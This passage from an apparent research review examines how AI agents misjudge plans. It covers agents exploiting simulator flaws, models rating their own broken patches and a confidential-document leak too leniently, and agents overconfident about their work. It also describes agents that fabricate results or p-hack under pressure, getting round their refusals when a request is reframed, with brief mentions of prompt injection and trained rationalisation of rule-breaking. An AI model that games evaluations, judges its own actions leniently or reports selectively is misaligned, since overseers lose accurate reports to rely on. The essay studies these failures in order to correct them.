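At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it had nothing to learn. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made tricks that exploited the simulator's flaws unreliable and forced the agent to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the real game, and the agent scored higher in the real game than in the simulator. At 1.30, learning became too difficult. The simulated scores only fall as the temperature rises, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to test agents in the real game to find that 1.15 worked best.

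A language model used as a simulator can make stranger mistakes. In an example from *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), an agent in a text adventure tried dancing in a closet. The simulator returned a message that dancing was impossible there but awarded ten points for it, and the agent took the points as a success. The paper uses this as an illustration and does not estimate how often it happens.

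*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if an agent can vary its behaviour continuously, an imperfect world model is almost always exploitable, meaning that it ranks some plan above a better one. The proof all but rules out a model that misses some differences between plans without reversing any, unless the model rates every plan the same. It does not show that the agent will choose a misranked plan, or that the loss would be large.

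### Diplomacy plans in simulation and in the game

The loss was large in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, which tested plans as well as the forecasts described earlier. DipNet, the program that imitates human Diplomacy players, controlled one country for ten phases. It succeeded if the country finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with. Supply centres are the territories that players compete for. From 500 starting boards in the real game engine, DipNet succeeded 65.0% of the time. The researchers then had it play from the same boards with language models simulating the game, and replayed its orders in the engine.

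| Simulator | Own orders only: success inside | Own orders only: success when replayed | All orders known: success inside | All orders known: success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 82.8% | 41.2% | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82.8% | 42.2% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% | 18.2% | 34.2% |

DipNet chose its orders the same way everywhere and did not search for plans that scored well in the simulator, so selection doesn't explain the gap between about 83% and 41%. When the language models had to simulate the opponents, they apparently simulated weak ones. Replaying DipNet's orders accounts for some of the drop from 65%, because DipNet could not adapt them to the real board.

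In another experiment, DipNet proposed up to ten sets of orders before each move, a language model predicted the board after each set, and the agent played the set with the best predicted board. When the model knew the other players' orders, more candidates led to more supply centres. With ten candidates, a Qwen3-1.7B model trained on 320,000 examples chose between them nearly as well as the real engine. When the same model received only the agent's orders, choosing among candidates gained the agent almost nothing. When the researchers then raised the number of candidates to 32, the predicted gain kept growing but the actual gain did not.

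The Diplomacy result is worse than the basic optimizer's curse. If true values vary as much as the errors do, the best-scoring of ten plans looks 2.18 better than average but is only 1.09 better, and the best-scoring of a hundred looks 3.55 better but is only 1.77 better. These scores are inflated, but a longer search still finds better plans. In Diplomacy, searching longer did not turn up better orders, so the model's scores contained almost no information about which orders were better.

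The simulated games were still useful for training. A policy trained on 1,000 real games succeeded 47.5% of the time in the engine. Adding 1,000 simulated games raised this to 53.5%, close to the 54.0% from training on 2,000 real games.

### Remedies and what they cost

An agent can subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each score, for example by running several models and measuring how much they disagree. Under the three rules for lost trips, the route cuts scored gains of $3.5 million and $2.5 million and a loss of $0.5 million. The average is $1.8 million and the standard deviation is $1.7 million, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves about $0.1 million. A timetable change that gains $0.4 million under every rule would then score higher. However, the penalty also makes the agent pass over good plans merely because they are unfamiliar, and it fails when all the models share a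 mistake. Three of the 53 papers that Bastani and colleagues criticise allowed for uncertain parameters, but this protects against errors only if the model has the right form.

An agent that compares fewer plans or looks fewer steps ahead has fewer chances to choose a plan its model overrates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon", a planning distance within which the model cannot misrank plans by more than a chosen margin. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that looks a short way ahead and plans again after every action. Its predicted and actual results differed little on a simulated task of swinging a jointed pendulum upright, probably because of the short horizon and frequent replanning, but this was only one task with 30 test episodes. A short horizon also makes the agent miss slow effects. For example, a bus agent that looked only one month ahead would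 never predict that passengers will buy cars.

Testing the winning plan on a second model removes the overestimate completely if the second model's scores are right on average and their errors are independent of the first model's. Lucky errors in the first set of scores then don't carry over to the second. Double Q-learning, a training method by Hado van Hasselt, does this within the agent by using one set of estimates to pick an action and another to value it. The drawback is that data reserved for the second score can't be used to choose the plan.

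*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared such corrections on simulated experiments and found that none was best in every case. Cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to choose an option and another to estimate its value, reduced bias best when the options were similar, but the uncorrected score did best when one option was much better than the rest. Uncorrected scores were also better for choosing an option. Correcting the winner's score can make it so imprecise that a manager can no longer tell whether the winner beats the existing option.

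An independent check is hard to get. Bastani and colleagues prove that a large overestimate can survive even when the second model learns from separate data, because both models can simplify reality in the same way. The Diplomacy results suggest how this might look with language models. Qwen3-8B and GPT-6-Sol come from different companies, but when given only the agent's orders, they estimated success rates of 82.8% and 83.6%, about twice the real figure. Comparing their overall estimates would not have revealed the error.

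The refugee researchers could judge a new policy without a model. This method counts only the refugees whom the agency happened to send where the new policy would have sent them, and gives more weight to unlikely placements. If similar refugees had a 2% chance of going to a city, each one who went there counts as 50. The method needs past assignments that were partly random, with known probabilities, and its estimates are noisy because few placements match. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the teams that had published estimates used such model-free methods and established real gains.

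The most direct remedy is to test in reality and repair the model where it fails. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained an agent inside a learned simulator of a battle game between two teams of five heroes. The simulator predicted the rate of tower losses well in the games it had learned from, but in the agent's own games it predicted 1.79 times the real number. Further training repeatedly cut the agent's wins from about 30 in 60 real games to eight or fewer within four to six updates. None of Kieto's measurements inside the simulator tracked this drop. The agent was learning to avoid fights, a behavior the simulator rewarded too generously.

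Kieto then retrained the simulator continuously on the agent's latest real games, removed the penalty for dying, and penalised the agent for straying from the version that had done best in real games. Its win rate rose from 33.7% to 70.2% on the favourable side of the map. It won no games on the other side, where the game's built-in opponent also won none when it played itself. Choosing versions by their real results brought back the ordinary optimizer's curse. The version that looked best before these changes had won 45% of the games used to select it but only 34% of fresh ones. The project used about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions. They were affordable because the "real" world was itself a computer game, and the whole project cost $382 in cloud computing.

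Because a city cannot close its bus routes thousands of times to improve an agent, it can require the agent to record every plan it scores. The city can also keep some months of passenger counts out of the search. Rescoring the top-scoring plan on those months removes the part of its predicted gain that came from luck in the data, but not any part that came from a wrong rule about how passengers react.

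## How leniently agents judge their own actions

Rescoring the winning plan on new data is a weaker check if the agent that wrote the plan also rescores it, because it may rate its own plan more generously. Suppose the bus agent writes a plan and, later in the same conversation, scores it at a gain of $2.5 million. In a new conversation, it scores the same plan at $1.5 million. The extra $1.0 million comes from self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or better when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

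The $1.5 million estimate may still be too high. If plans the agent scores at $1.5 million turn out to be worth $0.5 million on average, the agent is overconfident, and starting a new conversation won't correct that. Self-preference appears only when the agent compares its work with someone else's. The bus agent would show self-preference if it ranked its own plan above an equally good one from another planner.

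### The same action in two conversations

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the baseline format, the user pastes an action into a new conversation and asks the model to rate it. In the other formats, the action appears in the model's own reply, and the model rates it either in that same reply or after the user asks in the next message.

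In one test, the models wrote patches, which are changes to a program's code, to fix real software bugs. They then rated how correct the patches were, and software tests showed which patches worked. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones with a statistic called the AUROC:

AUROC = P(working patch gets the higher rating) + ½ × P(both get the same rating)

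AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly picked working patch above a randomly picked broken one. A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.99 when they rated a patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in their previous turn, and 0.89 when they wrote and rated it in the same reply. At 0.89, a model would put about 11 out of 100 such pairs in the wrong order, compared with one at 0.99. The score fell because the models were more lenient towards broken patches than towards working ones.

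Another test used prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The researchers planted code comments that encouraged insecure programming and kept the patches in which the model had followed them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. The planted comments may still have been in the conversation when the model judged the patch, so the attack could still have caused some of the extra approvals.

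Individual ratings sometimes reversed completely. In simulated office work, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had apparently just leaked them itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect. In new conversations, average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model as the author, named another model or gave no author. Changing how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating insecure code also had no consistent effect on the bias.

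The bias was much weaker when a model rated another model's patch, even if that patch appeared in the rating model's own earlier turn. The AUROC for those patches stayed at 0.99 in every format. A developer who tests a self-checking agent on a fixed collection of other models' actions could therefore overestimate how well it judges its own actions.

### Plans that the agent has not carried out

Most of these ratings came after the model had produced the action, so they are only indirect evidence about how agents judge plans. The code tests are the closest to judging a plan, because the model rates a patch before anyone has added it to the program. An agent does much the same thing when it writes out a plan and then scores it in the same conversation.

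The tests in which agents click on links and handle messages are harder to apply to planned actions. Khullar and colleagues describe the baseline as the model judging a hypothetical action in advance, while the other ratings concern an action the model has apparently taken. Because the comparison changes both the timing and the apparent author of the action, it can't measure how strictly a model would rate an action it has chosen but not yet taken.

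It also matters whether an agent grades its options in the same conversation where it proposed them. SimuRA, the web agent described earlier, grades its options with a separate prompt. If that prompt starts a new conversation, the model grading them has no sign that the options are the agent's own. An agent that does all its planning in one conversation lacks this separation, so leniency could make a harmful plan look better than doing nothing. In the code tests, leniency was greater for bad work. If the same is true of plans, it would also distort how the agent ranks them.

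Multi-year forecasts also depend on the agent's own later decisions, which models predict poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They used nine sets of tests and scored how closely the predictions followed the models' real behaviour across situations, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Predictions from a description of the situation scored 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the score to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28.

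The models also described themselves too favourably. Their predictions of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing their results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons. Still, it gives the city a reason to ask what a capable AI agent would do after the first round of route closures, instead of asking the bus agent what it would do.

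### Confidence before, during and after a task

There is more direct evidence of overconfidence about plans. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 difficult programming tasks that required changes to about four files on average. One agent did the work, and another running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points along the way, and after seeing the finished patch. The estimating agent could read the code but not run it. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating.

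| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Before starting a task, the agents overestimated their chance of success by 35 to 77 percentage points. Of their estimates, these most resemble an agent's judgement of a plan. The agents became less confident as they worked, but for GPT and Gemini the size of the drop was unrelated to whether the task succeeded, and for Claude it was only weakly related. An agent that stopped whenever its confidence dropped would therefore abandon attempts that would have succeeded as well as ones that would have failed.

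Seeing the finished patch did not help much either. In one case, an agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on a technical detail it could not look up. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. For all three models, the estimates made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than those made after it (0.64 against 0.55 for Claude, for example). With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

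Asking the agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, but GPT's estimates fell almost as much for working patches (11 points) as for broken ones (12 points). The bug hunt therefore barely helped GPT identify which patches would fail, and subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have done about as well. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for working patches and 18 for broken ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16, which suggests that these models found some real faults. The bug hunt cost about $0.52 a task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) takes another approach and trains agents to predict their own failure.

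Self-attribution bias can't explain these results, because a separate agent made the estimates and saw the patch as another agent's work. Kaddour and colleagues also checked for self-preference, with 25 patches in each comparison. Both models rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. Both models were too confident about both sets. GPT's patches did succeed more often across the full set of tasks, which may account for part of both gaps.

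### Favouring one's own work

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own work may be right. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200. The models then scored their own and one another's selections without knowing who had made them. They could not recognize their own selections by writing style, because each element was worded the same way for every model. Seven models gave their own selections higher average scores, but the models with the largest preference had often made selections that other judges liked too. The overall preference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two models that gave almost everything similar scores.

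The bias returned when the selections were labelled with an author. Those labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 7, than those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. This effect is similar in size to the one Khullar's team found for stated authorship. It is about 7% of the scale used by Chae and colleagues, while the half-point effect Khullar's team found is 5% of theirs. Khullar's team called their effect weak because moving the action into the model's own turn had a much larger one.

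Chae and colleagues repeated the label test with research proposals, which are more like plans. Labeling a proposal as the judging model's own, rather than another model's, raised its scores for novelty and excitement, slightly lowered its score for feasibility, and had no clear effect on its score for expected effectiveness. On this evidence, a label alone is unlikely to make an agent much more optimistic about whether its plan will work.

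Older models also favoured whatever name they had been given. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o to match good and bad words with "GPT" and "Gemini". It favoured GPT in 53% of its answers when told nothing about its identity, 94% when told it was ChatGPT, and 0.2% when told it was Gemini.

### What causes the leniency

One proposed explanation is familiarity: text like its own is more predictable to a language model, which might rate predictable text as better. But in Khullar's experiments the patch was equally familiar in both conversations, and the ratings still differed. The story experiment also counts against this explanation. The models did not favour their own selections, even though these were distinctive enough for a simple program to identify their source 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

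Commitment to an earlier answer fits the evidence better. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked a small Google model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then let it reconsider. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid its first answer and 13.1% when they showed it. The effect disappeared when they told the model that the first answer came from another model. The models they tested also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. This may be why a request to find bugs can lower an agent's confidence in good and bad patches alike.

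An agent can commit to an action before it finishes reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted a small model as it reasoned about its next move in a maze and made it choose immediately. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through. An agent that evaluates a plan late in its reasoning may therefore be defending a choice it has already made, although a maze is much simpler than a bus network.

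Commitment does not fully explain the leniency, because models were much less lenient toward another model's patch in the same position in the conversation. The bias seems to depend on both the work's position, which marks it as the model's own, and its resemblance to what the model would produce. The experiments also do not separate the effect of commitment from that of the instructions and reasoning that led to the action, which may still be in the conversation.

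Training can make a model's justifications less reliable. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that when later instructions forbade behaviour that training had rewarded, models learned to rationalise it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught models a set of rules and then rewarded them for breaking those rules. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models argued that the rules did not apply. However, rewards alone can't explain self-attribution bias, because the same trained model gives stricter ratings in a new conversation. Rewards may have taught models to stay consistent with what they have already said, but none of these experiments tests that.

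Having the model review its work in a new conversation is an easy way to partly reduce this leniency, whatever its cause. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared ways for a model to check its own output. It found no evidence that a second review in the same session improved on the first, but a review in a new session did better than the repeated review. Those two reviews also differed in language, so the new session may not explain all of the difference. Using a different model as the judge is a stronger remedy, but that model can still be overconfident.

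### Whether newer models are less biased

Khullar's experiments included no models newer than August 2025, so they don't measure self-attribution bias in the best models of late 2026. Related experiments suggest that some of these effects have weakened. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave models moral dilemmas and falsely told them that they had previously given a different answer. GPT-4o adopted that answer in 91% of cases, compared with 17% when the researchers attributed it to another AI. The gap was only 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 but still 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max. In *Who Flips?* (2026), all seven models changed their answers more often when told that an opposing argument was their own, by an average of 7.1 percentage points.

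Other effects have persisted. All ten models that judged story selections, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's. Blandfort and Pawar found no clear sign that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro predicted their own behaviour better than smaller models did.

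A reviewer can test a new agent for self-attribution bias by having it score its own plans twice, once in the conversation where it wrote them and once in a new conversation. If the scores differ, the reviewer should use those from the new conversation. Even if they agree, the agent may be overconfident in both conversations.

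## How defensible choices can produce the answer the evaluator wants

An agent that scores its plan in a new conversation still has to decide how to turn the city's records into a forecast. Suppose the city has fixed the baseline and the $5 value of a trip in advance. The bus agent can estimate lost trips from all past cuts, or only from recent ones. It can add an estimate for passengers lost on connecting routes, or leave them out because the records are patchy. It can count the wages of every driver on the closed routes as saved, or only those of drivers who will leave the company. A careful analyst could defend either option in each of these three choices, which together give eight possible results.

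| Past cuts used | Connecting routes | Lost trips | Gain if all wages count ($4.0 million saved) | Gain if only leavers' wages count ($2.0 million saved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Left out | 300,000 | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| All | Counted | 500,000 | $1.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| Recent | Left out | 500,000 | $1.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| Recent | Counted | 700,000 | $0.5 million | −$1.5 million |

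The average is a gain of $0.5 million. Neither an agent that reports a gain of $2.5 million nor a passengers' group that reports a loss of $1.5 million has made a mistake at any step.

Each combination of choices about data, variables and method is a specification. In selective analysis, an evaluator considers several specifications and reports the one that gives the result they prefer. This resembles the optimizer's curse, but new passenger counts would not correct it, because an analysis that leaves out connecting passengers would leave them out of the new counts too.

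An evaluator's choices can favor the answer they want without their intending it. An analyst who finds a loss of $1.5 million may suspect an error and try other settings, while one who finds a gain of $2.5 million may see no reason to continue. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths. In p-hacking, the deliberate version, a researcher tries specifications until one gives a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce.

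### Central banks and their own bond-buying

Like the bus agent, central banks have evaluated their own actions since the 2008 financial crisis. With interest rates near zero, they turned to quantitative easing (QE), in which a central bank creates money to buy bonds and so pushes down long-term interest rates. Their own economists estimated how well it had worked. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared those estimates with ones by academics, using 54 studies, by 116 authors, of QE's effects in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area.

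Across all 54 studies, bond purchases worth 1% of a country's annual output raised output by an average of 0.24% and prices by 0.19% at the peak. The central banks' papers reported larger effects on both, and their abstracts used more favourable adjectives. All of the central banks' papers found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic papers.

The most visible difference in method is that central-bank economists more often used models that derive the economy's behaviour from theory, rather than models that estimate it from past data. Both kinds are standard, and the difference does not explain the gap, which remained when Fabo and colleagues controlled for the type of model. The gap was also much the same when they looked only at published papers.

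They then followed the central bankers' careers, ranking job titles on a six-point scale and recording the first change in an author's rank after a paper came out. When the estimated effect on output was one standard deviation larger, the change in the author's rank was more favourable by about half a rank, or half the step from economist to senior economist. The link was stronger for senior staff. It does not prove that banks reward favourable findings, since economists who believe in a bank's policies may also fit in better there.

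Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, is a rough test of whether motive matters, because its leaders were critical of QE. Papers with Bundesbank co-authors found smaller effects on output than academic papers did. The evidence is statistically weak, but it is in the direction we would expect if incentives affected the results. Managers also have opportunities to influence research. Of 24 central banks that answered a survey, 38% said management always reviewed papers before release, and another 21% said it often did.

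Fabo and colleagues also give an innocent explanation. Economists who believe in policy intervention may choose to work at central banks, while sceptics stay in universities. Academics have a bias of their own, because journals prefer significant results. That bias can't explain why fewer academic papers reported a significant effect, since it should have made them more likely to report one.

Martin Weale had sat on the Bank of England committee that set the policy and had published a favourable estimate of its effects. He and Tomasz Wieladek re-examined the data in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* and found that some of the differences lost statistical significance under a method that gives extreme estimates less weight. Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) re-examined the original finding in a second paper with the main title *Fifty Shades of QE*. They saw no good reason to discount the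 extreme estimates, many of which came from influential central-bank papers.

Economists commonly treat outliers either way, so the dispute about selective analysis itself depended on a defensible choice. The difference in significance is more reliable than the difference in effect sizes, because an extreme estimate counts only as a significant result, however large it is. However, the difference in significance rests on few academic papers. About 88% of the studies found a significant effect on output. If every central-bank paper did and only half of the academic ones did, academics working alone wrote at most about a quarter of the studies, or some 13 papers. The career finding is also less reliable, because it depends on the effect sizes.

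### Official budget forecasts

Governments also forecast the results of their own budgets, and these forecasts can be compared with what happened. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) examines official forecasts in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, budget balances turned out worse than forecast by 0.2% of national output one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. For the United States and the United Kingdom, the three-year error was around 3%, about as large as their actual deficits, which means that on average these two governments kept forecasting that the deficit would disappear.

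Much of the error came from optimism about growth, which official forecasts overstated by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points at the three horizons. Frankel estimates that when growth falls short of its forecast, the budget balance falls short by about half as much. By that estimate, optimism about growth would account for roughly 0.9 points of the 1.5-point error at three years. A high growth forecast is easy to defend because nobody can rule it out at the time. Frankel suggests that greater uncertainty at longer horizons leaves more room for wishful thinking.

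Official budget forecasts can be too optimistic on average even if officials did not mean to mislead anyone. A forecast may describe what a government plans to do, and ministries may then overspend. Officials may set an ambitious target because they hope to get close to it. An unexpected recession also makes earlier forecasts look too optimistic. In Canada, New Zealand and South Africa, however, official budget forecasts were too pessimistic on average.

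Comparing governments with different incentives gives better evidence of motive. Euro members have to keep their deficits under a ceiling, and an optimistic forecast lets a government comply on paper without cutting anything. Frankel found that euro members' forecasts were even more biased than those of other countries, and more closely tied to booms. Canada's pessimistic forecasts may have had a similar cause, since a government that overestimates its deficit is less likely to miss a balanced-budget target. Countries differ in many other ways, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

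### Agents that start from opposite beliefs

Readers of an economist's paper usually see only the final analysis. An AI agent can log every specification it tries, so experimenters can see how it selects the one it reports. Agents' choices can vary even when they have no motive to favor a particular result. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock-market data and the same six hypotheses to test, and the agents differed substantially in which measures they chose.

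Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions: how immigration affects public support for welfare, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, 20 agents received a short paragraph stating one belief and 20 received a paragraph stating an opposing one. All 40 had the same data and were told to analyse it rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 specifications over ten rounds and then picked one to report.

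On all four questions, the two groups' results differed in line with their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. A gap of 0.008 remained, down from 0.020, so the agents' choices of method could produce a disagreement even when there was no real link.

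In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap widened as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and widened again when they chose which specification to report. For example, two agents found that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare, and each responded in a way that was reasonable on its own. The anti-immigration agent took the result as evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries were distorting the estimate, and planned to adjust for them.

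The measure of immigration mattered most. Specifications that used the number of immigrants living in a country tended strongly to produce negative conclusions, and those that used the number arriving tended to produce positive ones. The odds that a specification used arrivals were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

An AI reviewer running on a different company's model found no major error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86%). In a sample of 40, at least two of three human experts found no major error in 31 (78%). These rates are weaker evidence of the agents' skill than they seem, because another agent had checked the analyses and repaired faulty statistical methods before the review. The experts also often disagreed with one another.

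The experts read a summary of the reported specification, with about as much detail as a published paper usually gives. The evidence of selection is in the 99 specifications that the agent did not report, so stricter experts would not have solved the problem.

### What still moves newer agents

Assigned beliefs may have less effect on the results of newer models. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao's team used, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its belief.

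*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) also studied the immigration question, with 20 runs each of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An anti-immigration view written into the prompt changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or verdicts. But when explicitly told to seek results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, while its estimates stayed almost the same.

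The change came when Claude Code turned its estimates into a verdict. An analyst might decide to call a hypothesis supported only if four of six estimates are negative and significant. Under the instruction, Claude Code left out its rule rather than relaxing it. A bus agent could likewise list all eight results correctly, from a loss of $1.5 million to a gain of $2.5 million, and then conclude without such a rule that the evidence favours the cut. A reviewer who checked only the numbers would not notice that the rule was missing.

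Pressure can also push agents beyond defensible choices. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Code and Codex were asked to repeat published analyses, some of which could not be completed with the available material. When the prompt pressed for confirmation, both agents sometimes abandoned their correct judgement that an analysis was impossible and made up plausible outputs, filling gaps with numbers from the published paper. Accuracy on these impossible tasks fell to 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. Accuracy over all tasks did not fall, so the overall score alone would not have shown the problem.

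The wording of a request affects whether agents refuse it. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Samuel Asher and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 640 sessions. The agents refused open requests to manipulate an analysis until its result became significant, but complied when the prompt described the same search as a responsible way to report uncertainty. According to Miao and colleagues, this study and a similar one show that explicit prompting can get round the agents' safeguards, while hinting at a preferred direction shifts estimates only modestly.

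An agent can report a false finding without knowing which conclusion its user prefers. Gunsilius and colleagues created records of an imaginary employment programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on anything. They asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged them to explore. A valid test chosen in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect on 54% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88%, and GPT-6-Luna on 98%.

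The records contained nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured at two dates. If the 18 results were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant is

1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60

or 60%. Merely picking the best outcome could therefore explain a rate like that of Claude Opus 5.5. To reach 98%, an agent would have to search further, for example among subgroups of participants or different sets of control variables. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run. This did not solve the problem, because they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

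*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) holds that reliable analysis needs an analyst with both ability and integrity. The newer models in these experiments resist an assigned belief better than Sonnet 4.6 did, but a request for a compelling result can still lead them to select heavily for one. A city that asks its bus agent to "make the strongest case for savings" should expect the $2.5 million figure.

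### Measuring how unusual an analysis is

Because an agent can run hundreds of specifications cheaply, a reviewer can find out where the reported one lies among them. Miao and colleagues propose a statistic for this, the m-value:

m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result ≤ the reported one, share with a result ≥ the reported one)

Suppose the city has separate agents log 200 acceptable analyses of the bus plan, and four of the analyses show a gain of $2.5 million or more. That share is 2%, and the m-value of the bus agent's report is twice the share, or 0.04. If 60 of the analyses had shown at least that gain, the m-value would be 0.6 and the report would look ordinary. The m-value measures how unusual a result is among different analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value measures how often chance would produce a result this strong if the same analysis were run on new data and there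 were no effect.

To test the idea, Miao and colleagues built a reference set of 4,392 specifications on immigration and welfare, for about $100. Agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral instructions produced the specifications, all of which had passed AI review. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to clearly positive. The middle 95% of them spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the limited sample did.

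The researchers placed 897 analyses by 42 human teams on this scale. If the teams had reported typical analyses, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. But 13.5% did, and among the statistically significant analyses, 40% did. This is consistent with selective reporting, but the teams may also have used sound methods that the agents seldom tried. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that did not appear in the reference set.

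The reference set is open to dispute. Months before the m-value paper, the statistics blogger Jessica (2026) objected in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* to the similar habit of counting how many specifications give a significant result. Jessica argued that specifications are not random draws from anything, so the share that reach a conclusion has no clear meaning. Miao and colleagues partly meet this objection by defining the m-value relative to a declared way of generating analyses, but someone still has to choose what to declare. If the bus operator adds 200 analyses by agents told to believe in closures, and 36 show a gain of at least $2.5 million, the share rises to 40 in 400 and the m-value rises from 0.04 to 0.20.

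An unusual analysis can also be correct. If 195 of 200 analyses ignore the passengers who will buy cars, the five that include them will look extreme. A low m-value gives a reviewer reason to ask why the agent chose its specification, but it doesn't justify replacing the agent's answer with the average of the others.

### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues avoid the need for a reference set by testing the agent's own habits. They reset the agent and run it again on many random subsamples of the data. In some of these, the analysis it originally reported looks at least as significant as before, and in the rest it does not. An agent that chose the analysis for good reasons should pick it about equally often in both. The selection multiplier λ compares how often the agent picks the analysis when it looks favourable with how often it picks it overall. The corrected p-value is then

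corrected p = λ × reported p

On the imaginary employment programme, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again in about 10% of the favourable subsamples but only 0.3% of the others. The median λ was 19, so the correction would turn a reported p-value of 0.01 into 0.19. The correction reduced the share of datasets with a false finding from 98% to about 5%.

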